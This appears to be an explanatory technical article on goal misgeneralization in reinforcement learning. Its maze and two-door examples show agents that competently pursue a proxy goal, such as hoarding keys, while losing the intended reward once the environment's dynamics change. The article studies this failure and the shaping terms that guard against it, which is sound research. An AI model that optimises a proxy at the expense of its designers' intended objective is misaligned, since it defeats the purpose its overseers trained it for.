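# When a change in an environment's dynamics separates a proxy goal from the intended reward

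## Background: rewards, policies and environments that vary

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and scoring the results with a number, the reward. Training can go wrong even when the reward is right, as in a small maze game with keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it walks over, and when it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and then moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where it kept going out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. The reward was the same in both sets of mazes, but the change in the supply of keys had changed how useful it was to pick one up.

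### States, actions and returns

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$. In the maze, the state consists of the layout of the walls, the positions of the agent and of the remaining keys and chests, and the number of keys in the inventory. The agent takes an action $a$, such as a step to the left, and the transition dynamics give the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ of each possible next state $s'$. ("Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action.) The transition dynamics include the rule that opening a chest uses up a key. The reward function $R(s, a, s')$ assigns a number to every transition, so the rule that an opened chest is worth a point belongs there.

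A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule of behavior: for each state, a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward over time, and the usual measure of "over time" is the expected discounted return:

$$V^{R}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^{2} r_2 + \gamma^{3} r_3 + \cdots \right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the number the reward function $R$ assigns to the transition at step $t$, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in the starting state, the policy and the transitions. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite. As Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the alternative is to cap the number of steps in an episode, which is one run of the game from start to finish.

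Regret is the gap between the best return anyone could get and the return the policy actually gets:

$$G^{R}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi') - V^{R}(\pi)$$

Suppose a maze has two chests and four keys, opening a chest gives a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The best policy opens the chests at steps 10 and 20, for a return of $0.99^{10} + 0.99^{20}$, or about 1.72. A policy that first collects all four keys opens the same two chests at steps 40 and 50, for a return of about 1.27. Its regret is about 0.45, all due to delay. If the episode ends at step 45, this policy opens only one chest, and its regret rises to about 1.05.

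(The word has a second use. In much of learning theory, regret adds up everything an agent loses while it is still learning. Here it describes a finished policy.)

Regret measures how far an agent's return falls short of the best possible return, so it cannot distinguish a suboptimal result from a harmful one. Suppose two agents each get a return of 5 where the best policy would get 10. Both have a regret of 5, but if the return without any agent would have been 0 in the first case and 8 in the second, the first agent helped and the second did harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) therefore adds a baseline value, the return when nobody deploys an agent, and counts performance as detrimental only when it falls below that baseline. This distinction hardly matters in the keys-and-chests maze, where no reward is negative, but it matters a good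 deal in environments with penalties.

### One reward, many environments

An agent trained in a single maze can memorize a route. To get behavior that carries over to other mazes, researchers train agents on a family of environments. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) formally defines such a family as a set of contexts and a function that maps each context $c$ to its own Markov decision process. All of these processes have the same states and actions.

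Hallak and colleagues were motivated by cases in medicine and on the web. Blood sugar in diabetes patients behaves differently with age and gender, and visitors to a website click differently depending on who they are and what device they use. One could include the patient's age in the state, but no action changes it, so the enlarged state space would split into separate parts with no transitions between them. Hallak and colleagues found it more compact to keep one transition rule per context.

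Kirk and colleagues define a context as constant within an episode, though it may change between episodes. In Procgen, the suite of generated video games that Langosco and colleagues adapted for their mazes, the context is the random seed from which the game builds a level. The standard protocol trains on 200 seeds and tests on the full range. Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, give the example of a walking robot, whose context might be the friction of the floor and the weight of its cargo. Friction and cargo stay the same for a long time, while the joint angles, which are part of the state, change with every action. The distinction between context and state is not always this clear. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, objects that a static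 context is poorly suited to something like battery charge, which the agent's own behavior runs down.

In the general definition, the reward function can also vary with the context. From here on, the context sets only the starting state and the transition dynamics, and every context shares one reward function. For example, the number of keys is part of the starting state, and the friction of a floor is part of the transition dynamics. Beukman and colleagues fix the reward in this way because they want to study changed dynamics alone. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define the family of environments without a reward function. They can then apply two different reward functions to the same mazes and compare the behavior that each one makes optimal, which is the comparison needed here.

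A fixed reward is realistic in some applications but not others, and Kirk and colleagues' survey has examples of both. A policy that moves from a simulator to a physical robot meets different dynamics and different camera images, but probably the same reward. A self-driving car gets a new destination with every trip, so the context changes the reward as well. Assuming a fixed reward excludes cases like the car, but it also means that a policy's poor performance in a new context cannot be due to a change in the reward function.

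Return and regret now take a value in each context, $V^{R}(\pi; c)$ and $G^{R}(\pi; c)$. As Beukman and colleagues point out, a policy that can't see which context it is in has to act the same way in the same state whatever the context, so it may do badly even if nothing is wrong with its goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume in their main analysis that the policy does observe the context, so an agent that walks past the chests in one of their mazes has the information about where they are.

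### Proxy goals

The intended reward is the function the designers want maximized, and in the cases studied here they also train on it. A proxy goal is a different reward function whose pursuit earns high intended reward in training but may not elsewhere. In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, a mouse is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal. "Collect keys" is also a proxy goal in the mazes with few keys.

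Reaching the corner does nothing to produce cheese; the cheese just happened to be there. Keys do open chests, so collecting them is an instrumental proxy, a means to the intended reward that is treated as an end. How good a means it is depends on how the environment works.

Goal misgeneralization is competent behavior in a new context that serves a proxy goal at the expense of the intended reward. Langosco and colleagues formalize competence by comparing how probable two kinds of explanation make the path that the policy follows in the new environment. One kind treats the policy as an agent optimizing some reward function, and the other treats it as a "device", a fixed rule that need not be optimizing anything. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if the agent explanation gives the higher probability on average but the intended reward is low.

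They tried this in a small gridworld. One policy kept walking to the square where the goal had been during training, even after the goal had moved, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. Another policy, which had memorized a single route and moved at random when it started from a different square, scored 0.07. A third, which found the goal wherever it was, also scored 0.9999. The calculation therefore detects any goal-directed behavior, and low reward is needed to show that the policy is pursuing the wrong goal. Marklund and colleagues note that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers mostly judge by watching what the agent does.

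Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, deliberately use a minimal definition of "goal". Behavior is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. Behavior can meet this definition without the network representing the goal internally.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides some evidence that a trained agent can have a definite goal in an unfamiliar setting. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape, one such object at a time, and then put them in mazes with two objects, including colors and shapes the agents had never seen. Training had not determined which object the agents should choose. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, fitted on three quarters of the pairs, and the scores predicted the more frequently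 chosen object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. If the choices had been erratic, no ranking of the objects would have predicted them. However, the mazes were simple, and the experiment tested new objects without changing the rules of movement.

### Other ways to fail

Poor results in a new context are not enough to show that an agent is pursuing a proxy goal, because they could also come from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer acts competently toward any goal.

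Shah and colleagues give two examples that use the same agent. It has to visit colored spheres in an order it does not know at the start, and during training it can learn the order by following an expert bot. In the first example, the researchers flip the agent's view upside down and it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. In the second, they replace the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still steers expertly past every obstacle, but it follows the bot and collects one penalty after another, which is goal misgeneralization. The second outcome is much worse, because standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, while the agent that follows the bot ends up far below zero.

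They also require, as Langosco and colleagues do not, that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new context. They provisionally take this to mean that the agent would perform the task well after a little further tuning. An agent that gathered keys because it could not learn to open chests in the new maze would not meet this condition. This seems right, since otherwise any part of a broken skill that the agent still performed competently would count as a goal.

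Capability failures and goal misgeneralization may also need different remedies. Langosco and colleagues suggest that capability corresponds roughly to understanding an environment's dynamics, and the goal to understanding its reward function. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) applies this to an agent that plans with a learned model of each. A better model of the transitions would probably fix some capability failures, but the paper warns that it can make goal misgeneralization worse if the learned reward is wrong, because the agent then plans more competently toward the wrong goal. Such an agent could predict the effects of every action under the new dynamics perfectly and still spend the episode collecting keys.

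The remaining possibility is that the designers wrote down the wrong reward. DeepMind (2017) built a gridworld in which a box blocks the agent's way to a green goal square. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a longer route and push it somewhere it can be moved back from. The designers want the agent to take the longer route, but a reward for reaching the goal quickly gives it a higher score for pushing the box into the corner.

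Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization by checking the agent's score on the training reward in the new context. An agent trained on a misspecified reward scores well while behaving badly, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores badly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that the two can also occur together, when designers specify the reward imperfectly and the agent then generalizes badly from it. The keys-and-chests maze is useful because it excludes misspecification, since the reward for opening chests matches what the designers intend in every maze.

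Gathering keys may remain as good a strategy as before if the walls are rearranged but keys are just as scarce, while a surplus of keys makes it a bad one. Both are changes of context, and the agent may handle both with equal skill. The remaining question is which changes in the environment's dynamics cause a proxy that worked in training to fail.

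## What counts as a change in dynamics

"Dynamics" can refer loosely to the quantities of objects in an environment as well as to its rules. The keys-and-chests experiment changes the dynamics only in this looser sense, since the transition rules stay the same and only the objects present at the start differ. It still counts because a surplus of keys matters to the agent as much as a new rule would.

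### Kinds of change

The first five rows of the table are changes in dynamics in this looser sense. The last two are there for contrast.

| What changes | Example | Where it enters the model |
|---|---|---|
| The stock of a resource | A maze starts with ten keys instead of five | Starting state |
| The rate of regrowth | A felled tree grows back after 50 steps instead of 10 | Transition dynamics |
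| The effect or cost of an action | A step drains two units of battery instead of one | Transition dynamics |
| The time available | An episode ends after 45 steps instead of 100 | Transition dynamics, or starting state if the state includes a countdown |
| The behavior of other agents | A guide starts to visit places in the wrong order | Transition dynamics, if the guide counts as part of the environment |
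| What the agent sees | The camera image is mirrored | Observations |
| The reward | Keys earn points and chests do not | Reward function |

The standard taxonomy comes from Kirk and colleagues, who sort environments by whether the starting state, the transition dynamics, the observations or the reward vary. Of the 55 environments they surveyed, 42 vary the starting state, 19 vary the dynamics, and only one varies the dynamics alone. Their explanation is that it is easier to rearrange the objects in a simulator than to build a simulator with adjustable physics.

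*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) adds a fifth component, the mechanism that turns a policy into actions. This changes when, for example, engineers round off a network's outputs to save computation. The paper also separates what changes from when it changes, since a rule can differ between training and deployment or switch while the agent is still learning. Movement alone doesn't count as a change in dynamics. If obstacles move one square per step under a fixed rule, every state differs from the one before, but the dynamics stay the same unless the rule changes.

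The battery charge an action uses is part of the transition dynamics, while any points deducted for the action are part of the reward function. When Wibowo and colleagues raised the penalty for each move in a gridworld from 0.0001 to 0.1 points, they classed this as a change in the reward.

Other agents enter the transition dynamics by way of an average. Let $b$ be the other agent's action, $\sigma(b \mid s)$ its policy, and $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$ the rule for what happens when both act. The first agent then faces the rule

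$$T_\sigma(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

If the other agent adopts a new policy, $T_\sigma$ changes even though $T$ does not. In Shah and colleagues' colored-spheres environment, the switch to a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order was a change of this kind. A modeler who treats both agents as players in a game would keep $T$ and say that one player had changed strategy.

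### A different number of keys

In the full model of the maze, which tracks every key and chest, adding keys changes the starting state. Kirk and colleagues accordingly classify Procgen, the suite these mazes are based on, as varying in state and observations, not in dynamics. Langosco and colleagues describe the basic task as the same under different circumstances.

But people don't usually describe a maze square by square. They would say that keys are scarce, or that an agent with a key will soon find a chest. Suppose one records only whether the agent holds a key, and asks how likely it is to reach a chest within $n$ steps. In context $c$, this probability is

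$$P_c(\text{chest within } n \mid \text{key in hand}) = \sum_s w_c(s)\, f_n(s)$$

Here $f_n(s)$ is the chance that the agent, following its policy from the full state $s$, reaches a chest within $n$ steps. The weight $w_c(s)$ is the share of the time the agent holds a key in context $c$ that it spends in state $s$. For a given policy, $f_n$ is the same function in every maze, because the rules for moving and opening chests are the same. The weights differ between mazes, because in a maze full of chests, more of the states in which the agent holds a key have a chest nearby.

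For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose a maze has 100 open squares and each step puts the agent on a random one. With ten chests, the agent reaches at least one within ten steps with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.65. With five chests, the probability falls to $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 0.40. If the number of keys goes from five to ten at the same time, the probability that an agent with no key finds one within ten steps rises from about 0.40 to 0.65. These are transition probabilities of a coarse model, and they change even though every probability in the full model stays the same.

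The coarse model gives a precise meaning to the claim that keys were scarce in training and plentiful afterwards, and it shows why that claim sounds like one about how the environment works. But it can't replace the full model for working out the best policy. Its probabilities depend on the policy, since an agent that walks straight to the nearest chest opens one sooner than an agent that wanders. It also isn't Markov, because the next chest takes longer to find once the agent has opened most of them, yet the coarse state is still just "key in hand".

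### One rule for every context

The translation also runs the other way, and in that direction it is exact. Any change in transition dynamics between contexts becomes a change in starting states once the modeler adds the context to the state. The enlarged state is the pair $(c, s)$, and the enlarged model has a single transition rule and a single distribution of starting states:

$$\bar{T}\big((c', s') \mid (c, s), a\big) = \begin{cases} T_c(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } c' = c \\ 0 & \text{if } c' \neq c \end{cases} \qquad\quad \bar{\mu}(c, s_0) = p(c)\, \mu_c(s_0)$$

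Here $p(c)$ is the probability that an episode takes place in context $c$, and $\mu_c$ is the distribution of starting states within that context. The zero in the rule keeps the context from changing during an episode.

In a corridor of numbered squares, a step to the left moves the agent one square on a dry floor and two squares on ice. If the state includes the floor condition as well as the square, a single transition table covers both floors, with (dry, 5) leading to (dry, 4) and (ice, 5) leading to (ice, 3). An agent that trains on dry floors and then works on ice is therefore under the same transition rule throughout, and only the starting states of its episodes change.

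Kirk and colleagues build this construction into their definition of a family of environments. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) use the same formulas with an entire Markov decision process in place of $c$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reach the same result without enlarging the state. In their model, one parameter sets both the starting states and the transition rule, and moving from training to deployment changes only how often each value occurs. Their theorems therefore apply to both a maze with extra keys and a floor with less friction.

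A modeler can also take things out of the state. Walls never move during an episode, so one may drop the layout from the state and write a separate transition rule for each maze, in which a step into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Moving a wall is then a change in transition dynamics. Wibowo and colleagues instead count maze layouts as part of the starting state, and either choice is valid. Keys have to stay in the state because they vanish when the agent picks them up. If the state omitted them, what happened on a square would depend on whether the agent had been there before, and the model would no longer be Markov.

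All this assumes the context stays fixed during an episode. If it changes, the modeler also needs a rule for how it changes. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) includes such a rule for a hidden parameter that affects both transitions and rewards. Biedenkapp distinguishes contexts that the environment imposes, such as gravity, from contexts that the agent's behavior drives, such as motor wear. The supply of trees in Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld and the number of monsters in their Monster Gridworld can change as the agent acts. In such cases, the combined rule for the state and context stays fixed, but the agent can bring about unfamiliar conditions even if no one has altered the environment.

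### Contexts the agent cannot see

The enlarged model is a Markov decision process only for an agent that observes the context. Often the agent does not, as when a robot has no sensor for the friction of the floor. The equivalence therefore does not remove the problem, even though the enlarged model has only one rule to learn.

Suppose the reward lies at the right end of the corridor, and in half of the episodes someone has swapped the left and right buttons. In the enlarged table, the best action is "right" in (normal, 5) and "left" in (swapped, 5), but the agent sees only that it is on square 5. If it always presses "right", it never reaches the reward in the swapped episodes. If it has a memory, it can press a button once and see which way it moves. A wrong guess wastes two steps, one in the wrong direction and one back, so the average loss is one step per episode. Hallak and colleagues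 make the same point about hidden contexts in general, that each new episode brings some loss until the agent has worked out which context it is in. An agent without a memory may do better by pressing buttons at random, since it then reaches the reward eventually.

Ghosh and colleagues show that this pattern is general. When an agent can't tell which of several environments it is in, the best policy usually needs memory, and the best policy without memory is usually stochastic. A policy that is optimal in one of the candidate environments can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy for the whole set.

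A hidden change can also take a while to show. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left side of a room 70% of the time. Then that share drops to 30%, and at the same time the agent's camera starts mirroring the image. The agent still sees itself start on the left in 70% of episodes, so it can detect the difference only by moving. In a symmetrical room, it couldn't tell a mirrored camera from swapped buttons, because either way it presses "left" and sees itself move right. So an agent can be unable to distinguish a change in observations from a change in transitions.

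The agent in the keys-and-chests maze can see the keys, so none of this explains its failure. But an agent can see its context and still not know what follows from it. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a map that marks the right enclosure exactly. In the training zoos, the map is the better choice because the robot can learn to read those maps perfectly. In a new zoo, it may misread the map, and if that happens more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows is the better choice.

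In one experiment, an agent had to label photographs of clothing and could keep guessing until it was right. Given an unfamiliar photograph, the trained agent either labeled it correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess on every later step, with the photograph fully visible throughout. An agent trained where keys are scarce may be in a similar position when keys are plentiful, because it can see the surplus but no training episode gave it a reason to respond to one.

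### Which distinctions affect behavior

Whether a change belongs to the starting state, the transitions or the observations depends largely on how the modeler defines the parts of the problem. For example, Wibowo and colleagues assign noise in a robot's motors to the transition dynamics because they define the action as the command before the noise is added. If they defined the action as what the motor actually does, the noise would belong elsewhere.

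These labels poorly predict how much an agent's performance drops. Wibowo and colleagues reanalyzed published driving-simulator tests in which new weather and new road layouts both count as changes in the starting state. Policies trained with one method, SVEA, had a return of about 90 in training, 98 in mildly altered weather, and 3.3 on the new roads.

Wibowo and colleagues also ran gridworld experiments in which agents kept learning after a change, and scored each agent's performance and recovery from 0 to 1. When obstacles began to move, an agent trained with the algorithm DQN scored 0.84 and one trained with PPO, the algorithm Langosco and colleagues used, scored 0.39. When the agent's starting position moved instead, DQN scored 0.45 and PPO 0.57. These results suggest that there may be no general answer to which component is the most dangerous to change, but they can't establish this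 with five runs per condition and one size of change per component.

By contrast, a policy's return in a given context, $V^{R}(\pi; c)$, is the same whether the modeler puts the walls in the state or in the transition rule, because this choice doesn't affect which events occur or how probable they are. The set of optimal policies also stays the same, provided the agent has the same information under both descriptions.

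Several other differences that matter don't depend on the description either: whether the agent can observe the context or infer it in time, whether training included similar contexts, and whether the agent's actions can alter the context.

Formally, the enlarged state could also encode a change in the reward. But as long as the reward stays fixed, we can ask the same question about any change, whatever we call it: how much intended reward would the agent lose by pursuing the proxy as well as possible in the new context?

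## How changed dynamics pull a proxy and the intended reward apart

An agent earns reward by being in rewarding situations, and the dynamics limit how often it can be in each one. The occupancy measure makes this limit explicit. It records how often a policy $\pi$ takes each action in each state of context $c$, with later visits discounted:

$$\eta^{\pi}_c(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi, c)$$

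Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the occupancy measure as a long vector with one entry for each pair of state and action. If the rewards form a second vector in the same order, the return is the product of the two:

$$V^{R}(\pi; c) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^{\pi}_c(s,a)\, R(s,a) = \eta^{\pi}_c \cdot R$$

The reward vector is the same in every context, so a change in dynamics can affect the return only through $\eta$.

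A reward can also depend on the next state. Averaging over next states removes this dependence, but the average depends on the transition rule. Suppose entering a certain square gives a reward of 1, and then the floor ices over so that half of all steps toward the square fail. The average reward for such a step falls from 1 to 0.5, although the reward function is unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give the occupancy measure an entry for every combination of state, action and next state, so that one reward vector works under all dynamics. The shorter version, with one entry for each state-action pair, is enough for the examples here.

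Most vectors are not the occupancy measure of any policy. *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) writes out the conditions that a vector has to meet, the Bellman flow constraints. No entry may be negative, and for every state $s'$,

$$\sum_{a} \eta(s',a) = \mu_c(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T_c(s' \mid s,a)\, \eta(s,a)$$

The left side is the discounted time the agent spends in $s'$. The right side is the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. For a given discount factor, the starting distribution $\mu_c$ and the transition rule $T_c$ determine which occupancies are feasible, regardless of the reward.

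### A choice between two doors

A single decision can show how two rewards agree under one set of dynamics and disagree under another. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a key at step 1, and the key opens a chest at step 2 with probability $q$. The right door leads to a chest that the agent can force open at step 1 with probability 0.3. The intended reward is 1 for opening a chest, the proxy reward is 1 for finding a key, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

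Going left gives a proxy return of 0.99 and an intended return of $0.98q$, while going right gives 0 and 0.30. An agent that picks a door at random gets a weighted average of the two, so if we plot proxy return against intended return, the feasible points form a line segment with one door at each end. If the key works 90% of the time ($q = 0.9$), the left door is better on both axes (0.99 and 0.88). If it works 10% of the time ($q = 0.1$), the left door is still best for the proxy but worst for the intended reward (0.10 against 0.30). The switch happens at $q \approx 0.30$, where both doors give the same intended return.

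In larger environments the feasible set is a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and its corners correspond to policies that never randomize. Karwowski and colleagues use the fact that a reward function defines a direction in this space. An optimal policy lies as far as possible in that direction, so some corner is always optimal. A change in dynamics changes the polytope's shape but not the directions of the proxy and the intended reward. The two rewards may then have different optimal corners, even if they shared one before.

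Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two rewards as an angle. They first project both rewards onto the directions in which the feasible occupancies can vary, because a difference that no policy can exploit is irrelevant. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. With two doors there is only one direction of variation, so the angle is 0 degrees when $q$ is above 0.30 and 180 degrees when it is below. How similar "collect keys" and "open chests" are therefore depends on how the environment works.

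In their own experiments, they kept the environment fixed and varied the proxy and how hard the algorithm optimized it. In 19.3% of cases, the intended reward rose and then fell as the algorithm optimized the proxy further. They drew the rewards at random, so we can't use this figure to predict how often a change in dynamics will separate a learned proxy from the intended reward. It does show that optimizing a proxy can help up to a point and then do harm, even when the dynamics never change.

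### Distinguishing contexts

Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify contexts by what happens to an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly. Write $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy and $R$ for the intended reward. A context $c$ is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended reward:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi; c) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi; c)$$

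It is $C$-distinguishing, for some number $C \geq 0$, if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy has an intended regret above $C$:

$$G^{R}(\pi; c) > C \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi'; c)$$

The two-door context with $q = 0.9$ is non-distinguishing. With $q = 0.1$, the agent that goes left has a regret of 0.20, so the context is 0.1-distinguishing. With $q = 0.25$, the regret is only 0.05, so the context is neither non-distinguishing nor 0.1-distinguishing. Contexts that are neither exist whenever $C$ is above zero, and they penalize the proxy only slightly in training.

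A context is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended reward, even if the reverse is false. Suppose the proxy rewards a mouse for reaching a corner and the intended reward is for eating cheese. If the cheese lies on the only path to the corner, and the episode continues after the mouse eats it, every mouse that heads straight for the corner gets the cheese as early as possible. A mouse can also get the cheese that early and never reach the corner, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues still call the context non-distinguishing because training in it gives the agent no reason to stop pursuing the proxy. They prove that training for the highest average return can leave an agent pursuing the proxy if distinguishing contexts are rare enough in training.

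The word "some" in the second definition matters because a reward given only for keys does not depend on what the agent does after picking up the last one. Standing still from then on is optimal for that reward and opens no chests, so every maze in which the agent could open a chest counts as distinguishing, even one where keys are scarce. But the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained did open chests, so a proxy that gives 1 for a key and a smaller positive amount for a chest describes them better.

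### What an extra key is worth

Suppose an agent can reach $K$ keys and $H$ chests and has plenty of time. Each opening uses up one key and one chest, so the number of chests it can open is

$$N = \min(K, H)$$

With three keys and ten chests, the number of keys limits how many chests the agent can open. Each extra key lets it open one more chest until it has ten keys, after which more keys add nothing.

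In economics, the shadow price of a limited resource is the gain from one more unit of it. The shadow price of a key is 1 when keys are scarcer than chests and 0 when chests are scarcer. When the numbers are equal, an extra key adds nothing, although losing one would mean opening one fewer chest. Shadow prices also apply to the full decision problem, because maximizing $\eta \cdot R$ under the flow constraints is a linear program. *Next Best Action* (2026), which describes a system for choosing business actions, adds budgets and other limits to this program, each with its own shadow price. A nonzero price means that the limit is restricting the policy.

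A proxy that gives a reward of 1 per key assigns a key the same value in every maze. That value is about right in a maze with few keys and far too high in a maze with few chests. The error is harmful because collecting surplus keys takes time.

To see how much, suppose every pickup and every opening takes 4 steps, whatever the order, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The best policy for the intended reward alternates between keys and chests. It opens its $i$-th chest at step $8i$, and no policy can do so earlier, because by then it needs $i$ pickups and $i$ openings. The proxy that pays less for a chest than for a key favors a different order. Whenever a policy opens a chest just before picking up a key, swapping the two brings the larger payment forward, so the best policy for the proxy takes all the keys first and then opens chests. The two policies have these intended returns:

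$$V_{\text{alternate}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^{8i} \qquad\qquad V_{\text{keys first}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^{4(K+i)}$$

| Keys | Chests | Alternating | All keys first | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 2.56 | 2.46 | 4% |
| 10 | 10 | 6.60 | 5.40 | 18% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.56 | 1.85 | 28% |

The best possible return is the same in the first and last rows because at most three chests can be opened in each. The policy that takes all the keys first loses 4% with three keys because it opens its first chest at step 16 instead of step 8. With ten keys and three chests, it also collects seven keys it will never use, which delays every chest by another 28 steps. This delay multiplies the return by $0.99^{28}$, or about 0.75, and brings the total loss to 28%.

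In the middle row, the loss is 18% even though there are no surplus keys, because the agent gathers all ten keys before it opens any chests. The absolute regret is the largest of the three, at 1.20, compared with 0.71 with three chests and 0.10 with three keys. If $C$ is 0.5, both mazes with ten keys are $C$-distinguishing and the maze with three keys is not. So pursuing the proxy reduces the reward when there are surplus keys, but a larger number of keys can have the same effect without a surplus if the agent delays using them.

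Longer detours also increase the loss, even when the numbers of keys and chests stay the same. With ten keys and three chests, the loss is 8% if each pickup or opening takes one step and 48% if each takes eight.

A deadline can turn a moderate loss of return into a total one. Suppose the episode ends at step 40. The alternating policy opens its three chests by step 24 in both of the mazes that allow three. With three keys, the policy that takes keys first also finishes by step 24, so the deadline doesn't affect it. With ten keys, it picks up the last key at step 40 and has a return of zero. Without the deadline, the surplus of keys would reduce its return by 28%. Testing an agent on one change at a time would therefore miss the total loss that the two changes cause together.

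### Bonuses that are safe under any dynamics

One way for a proxy to remain harmless is for it to differ from the intended reward only by a term that never affects the best policy. Designers often add a term $F$ to a reward to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, and they want the optimal policies to stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works under all dynamics if the term has the form

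$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$, the potential, can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The short proof in Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, adds up the extra reward along a path of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T}\, \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the last state's term vanishes as the path gets longer. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts. The argument uses no transition probabilities, so the result can't depend on the dynamics.

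A bonus for keys can be made safe in this way. Let the potential be $b$ times the number of keys in hand. Picking up a first key then earns a reward of $\gamma b$. Holding it reduces the reward by $(1-\gamma)b per step, and opening a chest with it reduces the reward by $b$. If an agent picks up a key and never uses it, the discounted penalties for holding it exactly cancel the bonus. Hoarding ten keys therefore brings no net gain, however many chests there are. If episodes can end, the potential has to be zero at the end, so that the agent loses the bonus for any keys it still holds. The key-collecting proxy has no such deductions.

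A bicycle is the standard example of what goes wrong without a potential. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. A designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain a point repeatedly by going forward and back without ever reaching the goal. With a potential that rises by 3 from each position to the next, a move back loses 4 points, and the round trip loses 2. The slides also quote a real case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward a goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

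Whether the extra 3 points do harm depends on the dynamics. On a one-way road, the bicycle can't turn back, so as long as it keeps moving, it collects the same bonus on its way to the goal whatever it does. The bonus can do harm once the road is opened in the other direction and the bicycle can turn back.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any added term that doesn't come from a potential changes the optimal policies for some intended reward under some dynamics. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is also safe, since it scales all returns equally. The original proof allows dynamics in which any state can follow any other, such as teleporting across a maze. Jenner and colleagues showed that ruling out impossible transitions often doesn't make any other added terms safe. Potential-based terms are still the only safe ones if, wherever two different next states are possible,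 there are different actions that could lead to them. This is true, for example, in a gridworld where only the positions of the walls are unknown.

The converse covers all intended rewards at once. It does not prove that a particular proxy will fail for a particular reward, or that the dynamics under which it fails will ever occur. In any one task, a larger set of changes to the reward is harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes them. A proxy that succeeds because of the training dynamics differs from the intended reward by one of these changes, or nearly so, and is not guaranteed to succeed under other dynamics.

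### A frozen policy under new dynamics

So far the agent has pursued the proxy as well as the new context allows. An agent could instead follow a frozen policy, which takes each action with the same probability in a given state, whatever the transition rule. There is a limit to how much such a policy can lose when that rule changes slightly.

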